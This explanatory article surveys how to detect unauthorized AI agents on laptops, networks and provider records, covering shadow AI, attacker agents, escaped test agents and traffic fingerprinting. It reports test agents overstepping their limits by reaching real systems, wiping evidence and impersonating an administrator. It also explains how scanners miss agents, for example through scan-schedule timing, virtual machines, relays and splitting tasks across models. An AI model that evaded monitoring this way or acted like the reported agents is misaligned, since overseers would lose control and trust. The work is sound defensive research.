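# Detecting unauthorized AI agents on networks and infrastructure

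## What an unauthorized agent is and who could notice one

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. An unauthorized agent runs or acts on a system without the approval of whoever is responsible for it. It may be a coding assistant that an employee installed without asking, an agent that a criminal uses to break into a company, or an agent under test that reached the internet when its developer thought it could not. Detecting such agents means finding the traces they leave on computers, on networks and in the records of the companies whose services they use, and telling them apart from the ordinary activity of people and other programs.

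In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, identified its own models as responsible. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026), a blog post that sorts the year's incidents, recounts both announcements. Hugging Face had at least noticed the agent, but several threat models in AI safety are based on the assumption that agents could work unnoticed for a long time. How plausible that is depends a good deal on the kind of agent and on who is in a position to look for it.

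### One turn of the loop

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent acts on its answer and then continues. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of agents on company laptops, defines an agent as a program that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to act with, such as a browser, the file system or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). This definition covers both commercial products and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines.

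Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The harness, meaning the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory, takes it through four steps:

1. **Model call.** The harness sends the model its instructions and a record of the work so far. If the model runs at a provider, the laptop opens an encrypted connection and the provider can log the request against an account. The laptop also keeps the provider's name for a few minutes in its cache of recently looked-up internet addresses.
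2. **Chosen action.** The model returns text that names an action, such as running the tests. The provider can log this text too. An observer on the network sees only encrypted data, though its sizes and timing can hint that a model is producing it.
3. **Tool.** The harness starts a shell and runs the command, and the laptop's own records can show the new process and the program that started it. If the model had chosen to open a web page instead, the website's server could have logged a visit.
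4. **Result.** The harness reads the test output and puts it into the next model call. The provider therefore receives an account of what happened on the laptop, as far as the harness passes it on.

Not every agent leaves the same traces. If the model runs on the laptop, the agent's requests to it don't cross the network, and a tool that edits files from inside the agent's own process doesn't start a shell. Other traces, such as configuration files that list the agent's tools, remain even when the agent isn't running. Ordinary work on a developer's machine can leave similar traces, since installing a software package also opens an encrypted connection and runs commands.

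### Four kinds of unauthorized agent, and which of them hide

The most common kind of unauthorized agent is probably a tool that an employee uses without approval, which security teams call shadow AI. Canale and Soulis expect most cases to come from well-intentioned employees, who often do not know that a policy exists. They also describe a group of "builders" who write their own agents. Neither group disguises its software, although a builder's script is hard to find because it has no product name and no installer. In a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI, but not telling a manager is very different from renaming a program or running it inside a virtual machine. Canale and Soulis treat people who disguise their software in these ways as a separate group, evaders, and concede that a determined evader with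 administrator rights can defeat a detector on the laptop.

An attacker's agent is different, because the attacker usually wants it to stay hidden at least until the job is done. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collect real cases. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations. Agents did 80 to 90% of the work. Another case is PROMPTFLUX, malware that contains an instruction for Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's source code every hour, so that defenders who search for a known file no longer find it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their behavior enough to weaken most detection methods that rely on repeated patterns. They also say that almost nobody has studied what patterns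 attacking agents leave, which makes it hard to know how much variation would be enough.

A test agent outside its bounds has no obvious reason to hide. Its operators know it is running and may be wrong only about which systems it can reach. In the Anthropic case that Miner summarizes, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company gave it access. Claude reached the live systems of three real organizations, and in one incident it eventually recognized that a system was real but continued.

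Test agents have sometimes hidden what they did. Fortune (2026) reports that agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board. They made an account whose name matched an administrator's except for one Cyrillic letter. According to the report Moody quotes, the agents' reasons are unknown, but the effect matters more for detection. Someone skimming the wiki's list of edits would have mistaken the agents for the administrator.

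The remaining kind is a model running on computers that its developer does not control, because someone stole its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) or the model copied them out itself. If such a model has goals of its own, it has the strongest reason to hide, since it could be shut down if discovered. A running model is also not suspicious in itself, because open-weight models, which anyone may download, already run on private machines with their developers' consent.

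Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts the activity by what the agent does rather than whose it is, into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means getting unauthorized access to someone else's system, and breaking out means leaving the confinement that the operator set up. Both had happened by October 2026, when Sourbut called full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical but "perhaps nearby". Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* makes a distinction similar to the one between these last two types, separating a model whose weights have reached outside hardware from one that runs without safeguards on the developer's own computers.

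Which party has the first chance to notice depends on the type. The operator is best placed to see an agent break out, and the victim is best placed to see one break in. The Hugging Face attack, Sourbut's running example, involved both a breakout and a break-in, so two companies each had a chance to notice. After a full escape, the developer may have no view of the model, while insider infiltration might be visible only to the developer. Shadow AI fits none of the four types, since an employee let the agent in. Anthropic's test agents also did not really break out of anything, because the way to the internet was already open.

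### Where an observer can stand

Detection always happens from some vantage point, a place from which the observer gets records. Six of them come up repeatedly.

| Vantage point | What an observer there can see | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint (the computer on which the agent runs) | Processes and what they started, connections, installed software, configuration files | Agents that run wholly in a provider's cloud; often those inside a virtual machine; short runs between two scans |
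| Network link | Addresses, times and amounts of data | The content, and which program opened the connection; models that run locally; laptops away from the company network |
| Website | Requests to that site, their pace, the account behind them | The software at the other end; what it does on other sites |
| Victim's security logs | Logins, commands, files that the intruder opened | Usually the model and its operator; attacks on anyone else |
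| Model provider | Requests, replies and the customer's account | Work that the customer sends to other providers; models that run elsewhere |
| Cloud or payment company | Who rents machines, how much they use, who pays | Often what the machines are computing; hardware that the operator owns or has hijacked |

Someone inspecting an endpoint and the victim of an intrusion may both see processes and commands, but the agent's location differs. An unapproved assistant runs on the inspected laptop, while an intruding agent may run on a rented server abroad and send only its commands to the victim's machines.

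Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that no single vantage point will be enough against attackers. The campaign that Anthropic found in September 2025 ran on one company's models, so that company could see much of it. The people who attacked the Mexican government combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and a provider that receives only some of the steps may lack the context to recognize the attack. Splitting a job between models can also get around their refusals. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which malicious coding tasks succeeded 43% of the time when divided between two models, against 3% with either model alone. If attackers run an open-weight model on private hardware, no model provider can see what they do with it.

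This is a good argument against relying on providers alone, but such agents can still be detected. Each provider can catch misuse in its own share of the work. An agent that breaks into a system also has to send commands to that system, whichever model chose them, so the victim has a chance to notice too.

### How often an alarm is right

Having a view is one thing and reading it correctly is another. Four quantities describe how well a detector does:

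- Recall is the share of real cases that it finds.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags.
- The base rate is how common the thing sought is among everything examined.
- Dwell time is the time between the start of unauthorized activity and its recognition by someone able to stop it.

The first three together give the share of alarms that are real:

share of alarms that are real = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

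The top line is the rate of correct alarms. The bottom line adds the false ones, which come from the harmless cases.

The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on how common its target is. If half of the developers' laptops at a company carry an unapproved agent, about 99% of the alarms from a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will be real. According to Miner, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which it had reached real organizations' systems. Across all 141,006 runs, the same detector would raise about five correct alarms and 1,410 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 250 would be real. To make even half of the alarms real, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 26,000.

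Combining signals helps. If a second detector of the same quality examined only the flagged runs, and its errors were independent of the first's, about five real cases and fourteen false ones would remain, few enough for someone to read all nineteen transcripts in an afternoon. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two detectors that both react to a shell and an encrypted connection will tend to make mistakes on the same machines.

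The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. Canale and Soulis point out that a false alarm takes a few minutes of a security analyst's time. When the alarm is a notice on an employee's screen, it interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. Repeated scans make this worse. If 10,000 laptops are each scanned once an hour, a false positive rate of 1% produces 800 false alarms in an eight-hour day.

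For the rarer kinds of agent, recall and dwell time are hard to measure. Measuring recall requires knowing which agents the detector missed, which is easy in an experiment where the researchers planted them but usually impossible elsewhere. Average dwell times from real incidents have a similar gap because they leave out agents that nobody has found, however long those agents have been running.

### From a recorded signal to a named operator

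When people say that someone detected an agent, they can mean any of four achievements:

1. A system recorded a signal.
2. Someone read it.
3. The reader recognized the activity as an agent's.
4. Someone traced the agent to its operator.

Anthropic already had the records of its six runs, but didn't know what they contained until it went back through its records. By July 16, 2026, Hugging Face had recognized that an agent was involved, describing the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but it had not identified the operator. OpenAI named the operator on July 21.

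A defender can stop an intruder without recognizing an agent, since closing a stolen account works equally well against a person and a program. Recognizing an agent matters more for anticipating what comes next, such as whether to expect the same attack on hundreds of other organizations at once. An agent's presence doesn't prove wrongdoing, because companies increasingly deploy approved agents to administer their computers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that an attacker's agent can use the same tools and blend in with the approved ones. They list four questions for a detector to answer in order: whether the activity is an agent's, whether the agent is within its authorized bounds, whether it is malicious, and who is responsible.

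The usual standard in computer security is lower. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose framework many security teams follow, defines detection as the "timely discovery and analysis" of anomalies and other signs of trouble. A team can meet that definition without learning that its intruder was an AI agent. To find out whose agent it was, the team will often need records it does not hold, because its own logs may show only the address the commands came from. The next records to check belong to a cloud company or a model provider, if the agent used one.

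## Finding unapproved agents on company laptops

An employee's unapproved assistant ought to be the easiest of these agents to find. The company owns the laptop and can install monitoring software on it, and the employee usually isn't hiding anything. Security teams also have decades of practice with unapproved software, which they call shadow IT. According to *Shadow IT* (2023), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), most of it comes from people who can't get a task done with the tools their employer provides. The NCSC advises against blaming them, because blame will make their colleagues keep quiet about their own unapproved tools. Asking staff is therefore one way to find agents, and it may be the cheapest for agents that leave few technical traces.

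Tools for agents are common on developers' machines. Snyk, a company that sells security software for developers, counted them across nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, according to Canale and Soulis. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that gives an agent a tool such as file access or a connection to GitHub. The count didn't measure how many employers had approved the installation.

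### Records that companies already keep

Many companies route their employees' web traffic through a proxy, a server that logs which sites each laptop contacts. The company's DNS server, which translates website names into numerical addresses, can log the names each laptop looks up. To find unapproved services, a security team compares these logs with a list of known services. Microsoft sells a product that does this with a catalog of more than 31,000 cloud applications, but by default it can't discover applications outside the catalog. *Shadow AI in Your Systems* (Dommari, 2025) suggests an alert whenever a machine contacts a model provider that the company hasn't approved.

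Another record comes from the company's online accounts. When an employee clicks "Allow" to let an outside app read company email or documents, the account provider records the grant. Google lets administrators list every app that has accessed the company's data. Material Security, which sells protection for such accounts, counted 22,332 connected apps in the Google accounts of 21 companies. Of the AI and automation apps among them, 91% had appeared in the previous 16 months, most without formal approval. These grants can also reveal agents that run entirely in the cloud, where software on the laptop can't detect them. Business users can build such agents on automation services like Zapier, according to *How to Discover Shadow AI Agents in Your Enterprise*, an article sponsored by the agent-discovery vendor TraceForce.

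Software inventories list the programs installed on each laptop. Endpoint security products also record which processes run, which files they open and which connections they make. In June 2026 Microsoft began adding AI agents by name to its endpoint security product. In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) announced that the product could discover more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS. Shteinberg explained that the feature was needed because agents run as ordinary processes, so most security teams couldn't see their activity at all. Microsoft's published list includes Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw. If one user runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Microsoft's inventory shows a single entry.

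Now suppose that an analyst writes a forty-line Python script. It sends requests to Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use the company's models, and runs whatever commands come back. She pays for the API key, the secret string that identifies the customer, with her own credit card. Most of the company's records miss the script:

- **Account grants:** nothing, as long as the script works on local files and doesn't ask for access to a company account.
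- **Software inventory:** Python, which many of her colleagues also have.
- **Named-agent discovery:** nothing, because the script isn't on anyone's list.
- **Proxy and DNS logs:** a connection to Anthropic, if her traffic passes through the company's network or proxy.

The proxy log is the best of these, but it doesn't identify the program that opened the connection. If the company has approved Claude Code on the same laptop, the script's connections look like more Claude Code traffic. An alert on newly created keys, which Dommari also recommends, covers only the keys that the company's own systems issue.

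A company can block the analyst's personal key with the setting described in Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*. The company's proxy decrypts requests to Claude and adds a header listing the organizations whose accounts the company allows. Anthropic refuses requests made with any other organization's key, and the analyst gets an error message with instructions to contact her IT administrator. The setting affects only requests to Anthropic's services that pass through the proxy, so the script still runs if she works from home without the proxy or switches to a provider without such a control.

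### What agents leave on the laptop

For a script like this, the laptop itself is the better place to look. Canale and Soulis sort the agents found on Windows laptops, along with the software around them, into nine classes:

1. Command-line coding agents, such as Claude Code
2. Desktop agents, such as Claude Desktop
3. Code editors built around a model, such as Cursor
4. Agents and assistants that run as extensions of an ordinary editor, such as GitHub Copilot
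5. Programs that run open-weight models on the laptop, such as Ollama
6. Browsers and browser extensions with an agent inside, such as Perplexity Comet
7. Code libraries for building agents, such as LangChain
8. Home-made agents
9. Supporting software, such as MCP servers, relays and automated browsers

The classes overlap in practice. Claude Code can run inside an editor and start several MCP servers, for example.

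They also distinguish six layers of evidence. The table compares their findings for Claude Code and for a short Python program that imitates a home-made agent, both on the same workstation.

| Layer | Claude Code | Home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity (name, location, publisher) | claude.exe, recognizable by its install path | None; the process is python.exe |
| Runtime structure (which process started which) | Ran two kinds of shell | Ran one shell |
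| Network | Connected to Anthropic's API | Connected to Anthropic's API |
| Installation | Editor extension in two versions, a software package, a launcher script | None |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | Time of last activity in its project folder | None |

Claude Code leaves evidence in all six layers. The evidence in four of them remains when it isn't running, so a scan would still find it. The home-made agent can be recognized only by a connection and a shell, which disappear when it stops.

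### Behavioral twins

Endpoint security products have long caught unknown malware by its behavior. Agents are hard to identify this way on a developer's laptop because much of the developer's other software also keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs commands between messages. One example is *npm install*, which many programmers use every day to install packages.

Canale and Soulis turn this into a formal argument. They describe what a detector can observe of a running program p as a pair:

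x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behavior, which consists of the shape of its process tree, its file activity, and the number, duration, timing and volume of its connections. Its identity, ι(p), consists of the strings that name a piece of software or a service, such as a publisher, package name or server hostname. Generic names such as python.exe count as behavior because they indicate what a process does rather than which product it belongs to.

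A detector that relies only on a program's behavior can't distinguish an agent from a non-agent program that behaves identically. It either flags both programs, raising a false alarm, or flags neither and misses the agent.

It is easy to make a twin of an agent, an ordinary program with the same process tree and connection timing. For example, a script that contacts a model's API every few seconds and passes commands to a shell becomes ordinary automation if someone replaces the API's address with that of a public index of Python packages.

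The argument is valid, though Canale and Soulis call it trivial. How much it matters in practice depends on how many real programs are near twins, which depends on how finely the detector measures behavior. They concede that real agents may differ from real automation in ways that a better detector could use. Models usually stream their replies piece by piece, which gives the traffic a shape that researchers have used to recognize agents on the network. An agent also tends to run its next command just after a reply ends. Both features belong to β, so the agent and the package installer are no longer twins when a detector measures these features, and the argument doesn't refute such a detector.

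Identity alone isn't enough either. A connection to Anthropic shows that a process uses a model, but a chat program that never reads or writes a file makes the same connection. Canale and Soulis therefore look for both kinds of evidence at once.

### How the detector puts a name to a connection

Canale and Soulis's Agent Detector is an open-source Windows scanner that companies can run hourly on every laptop. It reads local records of processes, connections, settings, installed software and past activity, but not the content of prompts or files. When the evidence of an unapproved agent is reasonably strong, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge. It doesn't block anything because Canale and Soulis expect blocking to push people toward personal devices, where the company sees even less.

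The main rule for agents without a product name flags a process that is connected to a model service and has a shell or similar program among its children or grandchildren. Checking for the shell is easy, but identifying the model service is harder because Windows lists each connection by IP address, without a domain name.

Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its API, so a connection to one of them always identifies the service. Many other providers use content delivery networks, whose servers handle traffic for unrelated websites at the same addresses. The detector identifies these providers using the DNS cache, the laptop's short-lived record of looked-up names and their addresses. If the laptop looked up OpenAI's API two minutes ago and got the address that python.exe is now connected to, the process is probably using OpenAI. The detector compares what it finds with 184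 catalog entries for AI services, including resellers and companies that host open-weight models, and with 39 signatures of known tools.

The detector assigns medium confidence to a connection to Anthropic's own addresses, which is enough for a notice. It assigns only low confidence to a connection it identified through the DNS cache, until it also finds a shell.

### Testing the detector on imitation agents

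Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one Windows 11 laptop with 12 synthetic agents, written in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. None contained a working model. A typical one contacted a real model API every five seconds with an invalid key, received an error, and sent a harmless command to a shell it kept open. The synthetic agents therefore left the traces the detector checks for, but did not do the work of an agent.

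Nine harmless workloads served as controls. Three used the same scripts as the synthetic agents but pointed them at services unrelated to AI. Five were ordinary developer tasks such as installing packages and downloading code. The last ran a common programming tool from a shell whose settings mentioned an AI service that the tool didn't use. Canale and Soulis also ran three AI components that aren't agents by their definition, such as a program that queries a model but has no tools, and scored them separately.

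The tests compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. The name check matched only the file names of known AI tools. The interpreter rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its descendants. The any-program rule applied the same criteria to all programs. Each test started a program, waited eight seconds and then observed it for 24 seconds, during which the simpler methods checked about once a second and Agent Detector scanned three times. The table gives the majority result of five repetitions, run with an ordinary user's rights.

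| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Name check | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 |
| Any-program rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioral rules inevitably flagged all three twins. They also flagged *npm install*, so they misclassified one of six workloads even with the twins excluded. On the same laptop's everyday software, the any-program rule correctly flagged Claude Code but also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop. Agent Detector found all three AI components, while the behavioral rules found only the MCP server.

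Agent Detector's perfect score should be read with caution for several reasons. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights it found only 11 in the majority of runs. Every scan ran within seconds of the agent starting, when the DNS cache was fresh. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the detector after earlier versions failed some of the same tests. One version flagged the harmless shell whose settings mentioned an AI service, and the next missed all four agents whose providers use shared networks. Those tests show that the corrections work, but they no longer measure how well the detector handles unfamiliar programs. Even if the nine workloads were a random sample of what people run at work, zero false alarms would be compatible with an actual false alarm rate of about a third.

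The comparison between methods is more informative than the score because it supports the claim that knowing the remote service separates an agent from its twin, which the two behavioral rules could not do even with more scanning. Named products are also easy to find. On the same workstation, Agent Detector agreed with a separate inventory script on all nine AI tools it checked, including three that someone had uninstalled without removing their folders.

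In a first run, the detector traced an MCP server back through its parent processes to the AI coding agent that was running the tests. This was correct but useless for scoring, so Canale and Soulis then started each test through a short-lived launcher, whose exit broke the chain of parent processes. An agent that started its shells in the same way would probably escape the main rule, which depends on the link between the connected process and the shell.

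### The agents it missed

Three further tests targeted known weaknesses, and Agent Detector missed the agent in each.

One agent reached its model through a relay, a server with its own hostname that forwards requests to a provider. The relay wasn't in the catalog, and its address appeared only inside the script. The behavioral rules did flag this agent, but they would also flag a harmless program that behaved the same way. Another agent used a relay that wasn't in the catalog either, but it set the address in a standard configuration variable. Agent Detector found that agent because the variable's name refers to OpenAI.

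Another agent ran for five seconds and exited before the scan. With administrator rights, the scanner could detect afterwards that python.exe had run, but that is normal on a developer's laptop. Canale and Soulis say that many home-made scripts run this briefly, so this may be the most important miss for everyday use.

The remaining agent ran inside WSL 2, a feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine on a Windows laptop. None of the four methods detected it because processes and connections inside the virtual machine don't appear in Windows' lists. This gap comes from scanning only from Windows. Microsoft offers an add-on that lets its endpoint product monitor activity inside WSL.

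Containers, isolated environments in which developers often run software, raise a similar problem. The article by kenhuangus describes a Claude Code agent running inside a container, where the laptop's security software detected only the container program. *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration*, an advisory from DTEX, which sells employee monitoring software, reports that DTEX's software couldn't monitor activity inside containers either, but that the programs that set up and controlled the agent often ran outside them and left plenty of records. An OpenClaw agent installed directly on the laptop could be harder to notice than one in a container, because it may run as a single long-lived process that starts few shells.

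### Scanning once an hour

The standard installation runs a scan once an hour, and each scan takes about 0.15 seconds. This schedule can miss evidence that lasts less than an hour.

When a provider is on a shared network, the detector can identify the service behind a connection only for as long as the DNS record lasts. Canale and Soulis had synthetic agents keep one connection open to each of four such providers for six minutes, scanned every 15 seconds, and ran the experiment three times. All the agents stayed connected to the end, but the detector could identify the service in only 168 of the 288 scans, and in none after 295 seconds. OpenAI's DNS records last at most one minute, and the detector could identify its connection for 55 seconds in one run, ten seconds in another and never in the third.

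An hourly scan has at most about a 1 in 12 chance of running in the first five minutes of a long connection, and 1 in 60 of running in the first minute. Later scans can't make up for a miss unless a program on the laptop looks up the same name again.

Agents that work in bursts are a different problem. One synthetic agent contacted Anthropic every ten seconds, closed the connection after five, and started a brief shell for each call. Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random intervals, and the detector reported it at 15 of the scans, a little more than a third. If p is the chance that one scan sees the agent, and the scans are independent, the chance that n scans all miss it is:

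(1 − p)^n

With p = 1/3 and eight scans in a working day, the chance of missing the agent all day is (2/3)^8, or about 4%. That estimate of p comes from only 40 scans, so the chance could be anywhere from 0.2% to 12%. For a provider on a shared network, the detector must catch the connection and the shell at the same instant. It did so in only 4 of the 40 scans, which raises the chance of a miss to (9/10)^8, or about 43%.

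This calculation assumes that each scan's result is independent of the others, which was not true in the main experiment. The detector, run with administrator rights, scanned the same bursting agent three times in each of five repetitions and missed it all 15 times. At the rate from the random scans, 15 independent misses would happen about once in 1,150 attempts. The administrator rights did not cause the misses. The scans and the agent's calls came at nearly the same moments in every repetition, so each repetition tested almost the same instant. Success depended on whether the last scan began before the agent closed its connection, about 26 seconds into the test.

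On a real laptop, the working day makes scan results depend on each other in a similar way. Suppose the analyst's script runs for ten minutes a day and is visible for a third of that time. At most one of the eight hourly scans can fall within those ten minutes, and the chance that one does is 1 in 6. The chance of finding the script on a given day is therefore 1/6 × 1/3, or about 6%, compared with the 96% given by the formula for independent scans. If she starts the script at a different time each day, the company will need 18 working days on average to find it. If a timer always starts it at 9:15, scans that run at 40 minutes past each hour will never find it.

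All this happens without the agents trying to hide. An agent that can observe the scan schedule could avoid detection much more effectively. Agent Detector's published installer runs a scan two minutes after each logon and then every hour, and the notice that follows a finding reveals the scan time to any agent that can see the screen. A home-made agent that closed its connections and shells for a minute around each scan would escape every scan, even if it was detectable for the other 59 minutes. None of the synthetic agents tried this, and a well-intentioned employee's assistant has no reason to. This tactic would hide only the evidence that exists while an agent runs, so scans would still detect Claude Code from its folders.

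Scanning at unpredictable times removes this advantage, though it can't restore an expired DNS record. Scanning more often also helps. Each scan uses about 0.4 seconds of processor time, so scanning every minute would use around ten minutes a day. Privacy is a stronger objection than processor time. Canale and Soulis note that even hourly findings form a timeline of when a person works with an agent, and French companies with at least fifty employees must consult their works council before introducing such monitoring.

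Continuous recording would miss fewer agents. Sysmon, a logging tool from Microsoft, can record every new process, connection and DNS lookup, along with the process responsible. A rule could then flag any process that looks up a model service and then starts a shell. This should catch the five-second agent, and the log would keep lookups that are no longer in the DNS cache. Canale and Soulis propose this rule but did not test it, so its false positive rate is unknown. The rule would also still need a list of model services.

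### When no AI service appears in the connections

An agent that runs an open-weight model on the laptop sends no requests to a model service, so neither the proxy nor a provider has any to log.

An agent that runs its model locally may still leave some identity evidence. Ollama, a popular program for running such models, listens for requests on port 11434 by default, and DTEX observed OpenClaw agents using that port. A detector can also look for downloaded model files or the software libraries that run them. In the main experiment, Agent Detector found a synthetic agent that used a local server on Ollama's port. Both behavioral rules missed it because they checked only for outside connections.

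Much of this evidence comes from defaults that a user can change. They could choose another port, store the model under a name that doesn't identify it, and use a library that the catalog doesn't list. The model would still take up a lot of disk space and memory, but so do games and video editing. Without a name for the model or the service, the detector has to rely on behavior, which other software may share.

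DTEX lists several behavioral signs that don't depend on a known AI service:

- bursts of new processes
- chains of interpreters that start one another
- network activity with a repetitive rhythm
- activity on a machine where nothing else suggests that a person is present

Backups and scheduled updates can produce some of these signs too. DTEX gives no error rates and advises companies to test and tune such rules before deploying them widely.

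Unapproved agents are probably easier to detect or block on laptops that don't belong to developers. DTEX expects one of its noisier signs, the copies that agents make of their shell's settings, to be fairly precise outside developer teams. That seems plausible, because an accountant, for example, has little reason to start shells, so few harmless events on the laptop would look like an agent's. A company can also block unapproved programs on these laptops and leave Python off the approved list. Neither approach works as well for developers, who need Python and shells and are also the people most likely to write their own agents.

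An employee with administrator rights can switch the scanner off. Agent Detector writes a summary after every scan, and Canale and Soulis suggest an alert when a laptop hasn't sent one for more than a day. The alert would give the security team a reason to ask the laptop's user what happened, but it wouldn't identify an agent, and an unused laptop would also trigger it.

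## Recognizing agents from encrypted network traffic

An employee can tamper with a scanner on a laptop, but not with a recorder on the company's router. The recorder also captures traffic from agents that the scanner missed, such as the one inside a virtual machine and the one that ran for only five seconds. Because encryption hides the content of the traffic, an observer has to infer what produced it from the size, timing and direction of its packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Researchers call this traffic fingerprinting.

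Researchers did much of the work on recognizing agents from encrypted traffic to find out whether an eavesdropper, such as a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network, could tell which assistant someone is using or what they are asking it. A security team can borrow the methods, but it wants to know whether an unapproved agent is running at all.

### What encryption leaves visible

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides a message but barely changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a study of what encrypted chatbot traffic reveals, write the relation as:

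size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

The encrypted version of a message (the ciphertext) is longer than the original (the plaintext) by a small constant, C. Anyone who records the traffic can therefore estimate how long each message was, and can also see when it passed and in which direction. The destination's address is visible too, because routers use it to deliver the packets.

Each connection also starts with an unencrypted greeting in which the client program lists the encryption methods and extensions it supports. The list varies by software library. A method called JA3 condenses it into a short code, and its successor, JA4, sorts the extensions first because Chrome shuffles them. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) reports a test in which this code was enough to show that a Python client was not a browser.

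However, the code identifies a library, which many programs can share. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of this overlap, as well as a tool that can imitate any program's greeting. The analyst's forty-line script would look different from her browser but like any other Python program that uses the same library.

### Why agents produce bursts

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most services stream the reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Longer tokens make larger packets, and faster models send packets at shorter intervals. Canale and Soulis cite an attack by Weiss and colleagues that used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' replies and infer the topic of 53%.

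An agent's tools add pauses and transfers to its traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) recorded an assistant making an image, which produced a stream of text, a wait and then a large transfer. Even similar actions can look different. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares how Claude Code searches the web and how it opens a particular page. The searches run on the model provider's side, so most of the traffic stays on the connection to the provider. To open a page, the computer running Claude Code looks up the site's address and downloads the page itself.

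### From a recording to a label

AgentPrint, the classifier that Zhang and colleagues built, works in four steps:

1. It reduces the recording to a list of packets, each with an arrival time, a direction and a size in bytes. Researchers call this list a trace.
2. It divides the trace into 1,800 equal slices of time. In a three-minute trace, each slice lasts a tenth of a second.
3. It counts the packets in each slice and adds up their bytes, separately for incoming and outgoing traffic. If 12 packets with 9,000 bytes arrive during a slice and two packets with 300 bytes leave, the slice becomes the numbers 12, 9,000, 2 and 300. The whole trace becomes 7,200 numbers.
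4. A neural network turns these numbers into a probability for each possible label, and the most probable label is the answer. The network has learned from traces whose source the researchers already knew.

Before the first step, an observer has to separate the agent's traffic from other traffic on the connection. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user has one agent open and does nothing else on the web at the same time.

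### Telling fifty assistants apart

The AgentPrint study used fifty popular GPTs as its agents. GPTs are customized versions of ChatGPT that people publish in OpenAI's store. The GPTs and their tools run on OpenAI's servers, so the researchers recorded the traffic between a browser and ChatGPT. An automated browser on rented servers in Singapore sent each GPT up to 150 prompts, which yielded 7,311 traces. Zhang and colleagues varied the GPT and the prompt but kept the service and recording method the same.

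The result is an F1 score, which combines recall and precision. For any one GPT, recall is the share of its traces that are labeled as that GPT, and precision is the share of traces with that label that came from it.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. With 90% recall and 10% precision, for example, it is 0.18. AgentPrint's average F1 over the fifty GPTs was 0.866 when it could use all the traffic during a conversation, including connections to other websites, and 0.824 when it could use only the connection to OpenAI.

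Zhang and colleagues also tested AgentPrint on GPTs outside the fifty, which it was supposed to recognize as unknown. The two scores fell only slightly, to 0.848 and 0.812. But only 428 traces in the dataset came from unknown GPTs. On an office network, almost all the traffic would come from unknown sources, so precision, and therefore F1, would be much lower.

Zhang and colleagues gave similar GPTs identical prompts, which made them harder to tell apart. But they also made the task easier by leaving out GPTs that used no special tools and discarding text-only conversations of fewer than 500 characters. Even among the remaining GPTs, AgentPrint most often confused those that mainly produced text.

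### Telling ten models apart

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to identify which model had produced a reply. They ran ten small open-weight models on one server and sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each, for 60,000 exchanges in all. They kept the hardware and streaming software the same, so only the model and the prompt changed.

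Their classifier summarizes each trace in 168 statistics and passes them to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label. It reached a balanced accuracy of 97.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for the individual labels:

balanced accuracy = (recall for label 1 + ... + recall for label C) / C

Here C is the number of labels, so random guessing among ten models would score 10%. The most useful statistics describe bursts, meaning unbroken runs of packets in the same direction. In a smaller test, the burst statistics alone scored 94.2%, compared with 95.7% for all 168 statistics.

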